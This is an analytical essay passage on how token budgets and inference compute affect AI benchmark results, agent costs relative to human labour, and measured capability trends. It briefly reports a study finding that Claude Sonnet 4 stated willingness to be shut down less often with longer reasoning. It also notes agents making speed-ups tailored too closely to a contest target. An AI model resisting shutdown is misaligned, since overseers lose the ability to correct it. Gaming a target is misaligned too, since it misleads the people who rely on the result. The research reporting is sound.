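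Token use can also grow faster than task length. *Think Fast* (2026) studies questions that models can answer without a chain of thought, and measures their difficulty in both human time and the reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needs. A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon on such questions went with about 15 times as many tokens. At a constant price per token, the cost ratio would then rise slowly, by half for every tenfold increase in length, from 3% at one hour to nearly 7% at 100 hours. However, a model can sometimes answer these questions at once, which makes them quite different from days of agent work.

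The relationship is much weaker among tasks of similar length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings and the total tokens agents used (1 would mean identical order). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% needed more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A customer therefore cannot predict the bill for one job well from how long a person would take to do it. This result is compatible with AISI's because a trend that is clear across tasks lasting minutes to days can be hard to see across tasks lasting 15 minutes to a few hours. AISI also excluded wasteful runs by taking only the cheapest.

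Large token budgets can also cost less than an expert's time. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cybersecurity exercises, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If almost all of those were input tokens at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million, they would cost about $300. The expert would cost $2,400 at $120 an hour. Reusing stored results for text the agent has already read would lower the AI's cost further.

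Newer models do seem able to do a wider range of tasks, as Greenblatt assumes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that at large budgets newer models solve harder tasks, and more reliably. But they plotted performance against tokens rather than human cost, so their curves cannot distinguish longer tasks done at a constant share of human cost from gains that Greenblatt would call inference scaling.

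### Work that lasts for days

AI has much less of a cost advantage on open-ended work than on METR's usual tasks. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up would cost about $2,500 in human labour, or some 16 hours, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then ran six models for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026.

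METR calculated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, and called it the expenditure horizon. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. It was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

Opus 4.8's final improvement was about 1.5%, which would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. A full $10,000 run therefore cost 2.7 times as much. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing time for experiments, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that. But even if inference accounted for only $1,000 to $3,000, that would be 27% to 80% of the human cost, far above 3%.

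The work was also worth less than the speed-ups suggested, because the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. He would have rejected some of the other changes because they were too closely tailored to the contest's exact target.

NanoGPT is a hard case for agents, because people and earlier AI systems had already found many of the easy improvements. The estimate of human cost is also very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The bend in the agents' curves is better established than its exact position. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also found, on other open-ended tasks, that agents improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly as they used more tokens, while human contestants improved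 at an increasing rate.

These results are consistent with the 3% figure, which concerns tasks with a definite end. An agent can stop once it has fixed a bug, whereas one trying to make a program faster can keep spending after it has run out of good ideas. The results show that the ratio is not necessarily as low for all work that takes a person several days.

To settle the matter, testers would need the ratio of model cost to human cost for several generations of 2026 models, on tasks that take people between one day and a few weeks. The costs would have to include failed attempts, experiments, and the hours people spend checking and repairing the results. Testers would also need to record success rates at several budgets, since a single budget cannot show where the curve of success against spending bends. If each new model could do longer tasks at the same share of human cost, Greenblatt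 would be right about where the growth in bills comes from. If the share rose with every generation, even though METR or another tester had set the budgets sensibly, Ord's fear would be justified.

Such a test would be expensive, mainly because people would have to be paid to do the tasks. Timing three engineers on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would cost $432,000 at $120 an hour. Rein estimated that the human timings for METR's main set of tasks cost tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands. A successful AI attempt at one of the 40-hour tasks would cost $144 if it cost 3% as much as paying one engineer to do it.

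## Where more thinking helps, where it stalls and where it harms

A bigger budget can pay for more attempts at a problem as well as for longer ones, and the effect of more attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give only an 18% chance, and reaching 90% takes about 230. By this calculation, enough attempts will solve any problem that the model has some chance of solving.

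A benchmark score is an average over many problems. If a model that scores 10% had a 10% chance on every question, 20 attempts would solve about 88% of them. If it always solved the same tenth of the questions, 20 attempts would still solve only 10%. Real models fall between these two cases, so repeated attempts raise their scores more slowly than they would if every question were equally hard.

### Recognising a correct answer

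Making 20 attempts at a problem helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Picking one of the 20 at random is no more likely to give a correct answer than making a single attempt.

An imperfect checker helps most on problems that are not too hard. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, the first answer the checker accepts is correct 69% of the time. If the model is right 1% of the time, that falls to 17%. Extra attempts do not raise these percentages, because the expected ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted stays the same.

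Some systems use a learned model to score candidate answers and pick the best. Hariri and colleagues point to evidence that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. With more candidates, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one the scorer has overrated. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it works reliably only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote among many attempts will almost always be right. If 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong, and adding attempts lowers accuracy from 30% towards zero. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it does not work directly for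 essays or long programs.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published the broadest test so far of how performance changes with token budget. They ran three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's existing data on two cybersecurity tests (a set of 71 short hacking challenges and The Last Ones), which brought the number of models to 12. The budget limits ranged from 5 million total tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones.

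A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition it received only an acknowledgement after each answer, and in the other it received feedback on whether the answer was correct. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. A run ended when the model ran out of tokens, kept submitting equivalent answers or, in the feedback condition, got the task right. Each model had five runs per task in each condition.

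The table shows how much success rose when the token budget increased from the most that published evaluations usually allow to the most that McFadyen and colleagues tested. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
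| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat only because the tested budget was less than 1.4 times the usual one. HealthBench is flat even with 600 times as many tokens, which added almost nothing to the score. The FrontierMath figure has a margin of error of ±11 points and covers only 12 problems, which some of the newer models may have seen in training.

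McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model could not tell which one. Their curves therefore cannot fall, so the study cannot show whether working longer does harm. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The change in scoring made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

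To decide whether a curve had levelled off, they measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth is classed as weak if g is below 1. A curve therefore counts as still rising if it gained at least 0.3 points in the last doubling, which is three extra successes with 100 tasks and ten runs of each. This threshold is very low, because at that rate it would take ten billion times as many tokens to gain ten points.

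By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving. Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before 5 million tokens. All six levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

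The results in AISI's blog post on this work seem to contradict the figures for software because the two cover different token ranges. The post reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. McFadyen and colleagues measured their 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro starting from 16 million tokens, which is above the blog post's whole range. Most of the improvement on both benchmarks evidently comes at budgets below the largest in common use.

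The starting point also matters for TerminalBench. Its 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Standard tests therefore stop most tasks much earlier, and they understate the score possible with more tokens by more than the 1.3 points in the table.

### Feedback and repeated mistakes

Submitting several answers raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam) over the first submission. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all of this gain came within the first three or four submissions.

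Feedback on whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they could not easily find their own mistakes. Feedback also helped somewhat on SWE-Bench Pro, but it had no clear effect on TerminalBench, FrontierMath or HealthBench. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, the models could run code to test their work, which may have made outside feedback less useful. On HealthBench they had no tools, but the feedback was only a total score, which did not show them what was missing.

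Most failed runs ended before using up their token budget. Models often kept submitting equivalent answers until the software stopped them, even when they had information showing that those answers were wrong. Such stops ended 99% of failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 86% on FrontierMath. A larger token budget alone would have changed little in those runs, because the models had stopped producing new ideas. On TerminalBench, however, 39% of failed runs used their whole budget.

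### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten independent runs that each used a tenth of it. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them solved the task, which again assumes that someone can recognise the right answer.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
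| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |

Splitting a token budget across several runs works well for questions that take little work to answer. But a software task may need a million tokens just to explore the code and test a change, so ten shorter runs can all fail.

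The results for Humanity's Last Exam also fell well short of what the formula at the start of this section predicts. If every question had a 30% chance of success per run, ten runs would solve 97% of them. The actual ten runs solved 61%, so the failures must have been concentrated on the same questions.

The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers, and its scores typically differed by 0.24 from those of two stronger judges, on a scale where McFadyen and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.38. They take the best of ten runs, so one generous grade is enough for a pass. This favours errors that raise the score, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go in both directions. The problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1 of 2,186 answers that both stronger judges considered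 wrong.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. At least for the strongest models on hard mathematics, this fits Brown's view that a longer chain of thought generally uses compute better than parallel attempts.

### What improves in newer models

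A newer model could score higher because it solves tasks that older ones cannot, solves the same tasks more reliably, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent runs. For tasks of average difficulty, they estimated how reach changed between the oldest and newest models.

By this estimate, the chance that a task was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking challenges, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. The increases on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro were much smaller. Harder tasks accounted for more of the gain on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. Reliability on tasks within reach improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

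Token savings were less consistent. The newest models used about 75% fewer output tokens per solved task on the hacking challenges, half as many on HealthBench, and about a third fewer on TerminalBench, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These figures partly depend on which tasks each model solved. Among hacking challenges that every model could solve, the saving was about 60%.

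Brown's claim that stronger models gain more from each increase in budget holds on some benchmarks. Newer models gained more on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the size of the gain had little to do with release date on the other three benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues examined. Averages also hide some losses. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

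### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The clearest evidence of harm comes from tasks that researchers designed to cause it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models from 2025 on tasks where longer reasoning made answers worse. In the simplest task, models were told that someone has an apple and an orange, and had to say how many fruits that person has. The answer was always two, but the researchers inserted irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of program code between the description and the question.

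Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. It tended to return to the irrelevant details even after considering the simple answer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on these questions, but it did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. Adding irrelevant statements to those questions improved its accuracy, probably because they made the resemblance less obvious.

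In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their lives. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected the problem.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either requested a set amount of reasoning, or let the model answer freely five times and compared its shorter and longer responses. When DeepSeek-R1 answered freely, its accuracy on the fruit question with five mathematical distractions fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest, but it showed no such fall when they requested a set amount. A long response may be a symptom of confusion, so comparing free responses by length can exaggerate the harm done by extra reasoning. The declines that did occur with requested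 amounts are better evidence that length itself was the cause.

Longer reasoning also changed some of the preferences models stated. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to be shut down 60% of the time without extended reasoning and 47% of the time with the most extended reasoning. Answers changed little for most other models and safety questions.

Gema and colleagues found no comparable harm on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not that it usually does. Others have found milder losses on ordinary benchmarks. The January 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues past that peak.

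*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026) measured this in six open models by asking for an answer at many points during the reasoning. By the end, average accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak, depending on the model. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, losses became more common. Some of the measured loss may be noise, because the highest of many measurements is partly luck. The models were also small or fairly old, and three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

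Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the fall to limits in how much earlier text the attention mechanism can use effectively. It contrasts this with Wu and colleagues' explanation that each step has some chance of error and the errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues also found that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models improve. If so, accuracy that peaks early could mean that a model has finished the useful work sooner, and its peak might still be higher than an older model's.

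### Choosing among ways to use compute

The effect of length also depends on the model and on how hard the problem is. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on three sets of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, using eight open models that generated more than 30 billion tokens in total. The table gives the accuracy of shorter and longer responses from four of the reasoning models, counting only the problems on which that model produced both.

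| Model | Easy, shorter | Easy, longer | Hard, shorter | Hard, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On easy problems, every model was more accurate when it wrote less. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B did twice as well with its longer responses, but R1 did worse with longer ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the difference, because R1's training algorithm is known to favour certain lengths. They did not test this by training models with different methods, and the models differ in many other ways.

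Voting among eight responses was generally the most accurate method, but it used a lot of compute. Taking the first response to finish and stopping the others uses less. On the 2024 AIME, taking the first response scored 80% with QwQ-32B, against 83% for voting, but 40% with Qwen3-32B, against 90% for voting. For the same number of tokens, voting among only the longest responses was more accurate than voting among all responses in one of 32 comparisons.

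Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and repeatedly extends the ones the model considers most probable, did badly. With Qwen3-235B, a model without special reasoning training, it solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, while voting solved 83% with a similar number of tokens. The most probable text is not necessarily the most correct, so spending more compute to find it can be counterproductive. This result does not rule out that search could help when it uses a good judge of partial solutions.

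How a system divides its reasoning across calls may matter as much as the total amount. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens because earlier results for Humanity's Last Exam had shown accuracy peaking at about that point. Yet on the same benchmark, success kept rising well past 64,000 total tokens when a run could include many calls and submissions. Part of that rise comes from counting a run as successful if any submission was correct. But the rise also suggests that a model can benefit from stopping, answering and trying a different approach even when reasoning for longer without interruption would not help.

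### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be together.

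Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning at the same number of tokens. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to reason less, even though they had plenty of tokens left under a limit of up to 64,000. If this pattern is general, raising the limit will not help with the hardest problems, because the models will not use the extra tokens.

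*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, challenged the experiment. Its strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that Shojaee and colleagues specified, so they had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested both puzzles, also criticised the unsolvable cases.

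Lawsen also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they did not write out very long lists of moves. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes more than 64,000. But most models had already failed by nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that they did not reach the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no response reached it. Token limits were probably not the main cause, though the models may still have failed because they stopped writing early.

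Occasional mistakes on individual moves could produce much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would complete seven disks in 53% of attempts, eight in 28%, nine in 8% and ten in less than 1%. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so success drops abruptly even though the model is just as accurate on each move. Such mistakes would not explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

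When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they were usually correct and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. This was a small test, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training. The test shows that the models knew the method, while Shojaee and colleagues tested whether models could carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. An agent that can run code only needs to know the method, so the collapse is a poor guide to what agents can do on such puzzles. It is more relevant to long tasks that nobody can reduce to a short program.

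### What extra effort does for 2026 models

The models in these disputes are now old, and newer ones show both large gains from longer thinking and almost none. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's results for V4.1-Flash, which averaged 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort setting of 25 and 76.3% at 100, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens at the higher setting. One would expect the largest gains on reasoning benchmarks, but the result shows that longer reasoning still improves scores on some standard tests.

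*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found much less benefit from more thinking on visual tasks that require careful inspection of an image. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to its highest setting multiplied the cost per question by nearly 100 but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or seven more correct answers on an 85-question test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy did not improve at 31 times the cost. The models had failed to extract the right information from the image, and further reasoning could not supply it.

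*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also found that effort made no significant difference on two tests of understanding what other people believe. These results show wasted compute more than harm. To find out whether current models still get worse with longer thinking, testers would need to repeat Gema and colleagues' experiments at each model's built-in effort settings. That would also avoid judging the effect of length from responses that happened to be long.

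### Conditions for further gains

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. The other results add some requirements. More compute is likely to raise success when:

- the model has some chance of solving the problem, and its attempts do not all fail in the same way;
- a test, a proof checker or a reliable judge can identify the successes;
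- the task needs more useful work than the current budget allows;
- the model already has the necessary information or can obtain it, and keeps trying new approaches.

There is little evidence on whether more thinking helps with work that can't be checked automatically. HealthBench is the main example, and its flat curve might come from the grading or the set-up rather than a limit in the models. A better test would have experts grade a model's final answer at several thinking budgets, with no credit for better answers it discarded.

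It is also hard to tell whether a model has a small chance of solving a problem or none at all. After five failures, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the Erdős tests, GPT-6 Astra failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the problems. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7%. But it could still have been 1%, in which case about 230 attempts per problem would give a 90% chance of a solution. At $300 an attempt, that would cost $69,000 per problem.

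## How the token budget changes the measured trend

When testers give newer models larger token budgets than older ones, the trend in scores reflects both the budgets and the models. But if they give every model the same small budget, the trend can leave out much of what the newer ones can do. The two best-known measures of AI progress both began to rise faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Some of that acceleration may therefore depend on how much computation testers allowed.

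### The recorded acceleration

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the highest score on its capabilities index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate of improvement rises on April 8, 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1, so progress fairly clearly sped up, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

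METR (2026) recalculated its doubling times in January 2026, after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
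| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not test pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so the first row uses the old estimates for those models. The other rows show that the choice of tasks affects the rate. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

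Errors in those human times seem to matter more for the horizons than for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ. The reanalysis did not vary the token budgets.

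Figures published since October 2026 show no slowdown. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on an account in The Information, reports that the update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about one working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is longer than the 89 days in the table, but METR has changed its tasks again, so the difference does not show that growth has slowed.

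OpenAI keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. A Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the growth of OpenAI's version at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, and the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in Epoch AI's earlier fit.

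### Why the timing does not settle the cause

The acceleration seems to have started before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its start date ends on August 19, 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12. The best score had also risen before then, from 126.6 in February with Claude 3 Opus to 132.3 in May with Gemini 1.5 Pro, neither of which was a reasoning model.

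That evidence is weaker than it looks. The margins of error for those two scores overlap, and Epoch AI's method may favour an early date. Because the two lines have to meet, a sudden jump in scores would pull the bend back to before the jump. Such a jump occurred in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.3, ten points above Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI also did not compare its two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve, which would have no particular date to explain.

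A single jump from reasoning would not account for all of the faster growth either. In the eleven months from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, the best score rose another 11.7 points, or nearly 13 points a year, well above the earlier rate of 8.3. Better training and more thinking could both have contributed, but their effects can't be separated using the index, because it includes models at many different settings. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000, GPT-5 at "high" effort and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh".

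*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. This explanation is hard to test separately from longer reasoning, because models learned to reason for longer through reinforcement learning.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes thinking budgets out of the comparison by forbidding written reasoning on 43 benchmarks from different fields. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of leading models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizons have doubled nearly twice as often over the same years. This suggests that a good part of METR's trend comes from models' growing ability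 to use tokens. We can't tell from this comparison how large that part is, because METR's tasks are mostly agent work in software and the 43 benchmarks consist of questions.

The same difficulty arises with a more recent acceleration. METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic in 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that would not rule out a contribution from larger inference budgets during testing.

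METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Another reason for caution is that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one sudden step, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

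### The same models at two budgets

AISI's July 2026 analysis shows the effect of token budgets most directly, because it compares the same models on the same cybersecurity tasks at different budgets. The best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million total tokens per task, and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

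AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a limit of 2.5 million, it can't finish any task longer than two and a half hours. This doesn't change the result for an older model that can only do tasks of up to an hour, but a newer model that could do ten-hour tasks appears to manage only two and a half. As more models reach the limit, their measured horizons bunch up below it and the trend flattens, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

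AISI's fitted relationship between tokens and human time implies that 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks that take humans 20 to 70 times as long. The measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so at 50 million tokens the models must often have failed for reasons other than the token limit.

A sevenfold increase is still large. It equals 2.8 doublings, more than any of the corrections to human times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would produce.

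The 60% figure does not apply to AISI's earlier estimate that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months, which also used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That estimate covers models since late 2024, while the 60% compares two fits to models from the past year, when growth was faster at either budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times from those two fits of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, or about 89 days, which is within the range for the smaller budget and about twice the doubling time at the larger one.

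All of these doubling times come from a few leading models over a single year, in a field where agents can test their own work. AISI also appears to have estimated the small-budget results by counting the runs that had succeeded before reaching each token limit. A model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently and done better, so the true effect of the budget may be smaller than measured.

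AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit in the same way from very large budgets. So there is no general correction that would turn a small-budget trend into a large-budget one.

### Two errors in comparing models

The following example is invented. A tester measures the time horizons of two models, released a year apart, at two budgets.

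| | 1 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Newer model | 2 hours | 8 hours |

With only the small token budget, the measured horizon doubles in a year, and the newer model seems unable to do tasks longer than two hours. With the large budget, the horizon quadruples over the same year, a doubling time of six months, and the newer model can do eight-hour tasks. The first error is to treat the small-budget result as the limit of what the newer model can do, or as the only rate at which models are improving.

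The second error instead overstates the growth. Suppose the tester measured the older model at one million tokens a year ago, has since raised the limit, and measures the newer model at 20 million. The horizon seems to have grown from one hour to eight, a doubling every four months. No row or column of the table shows growth that fast. The tester has credited the newer model with a gain that came partly from the bigger budget.

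The eightfold increase doesn't divide neatly between the two causes, because the split depends on which one the tester changes first. If the model changes first, it contributes a factor of two and the budget a factor of four, but if the budget changes first, the factors are reversed, because the newer model makes better use of the extra tokens. Ord's attempt to separate the gains from training and from longer reasoning had the same problem. Readers can see this if the tester reports all four results, one for each model at each budget, instead of a single growth rate.

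Both kinds of change can also happen together outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Spending on agents also rose. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. iXBT adds that the agents' daily working time per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days.

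Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger budgets rather than better models. But researchers may have started more agents, so spending per person does not show how much went to each attempt. OpenAI also warns that, as the models improved, staff may have changed which tasks they gave them.

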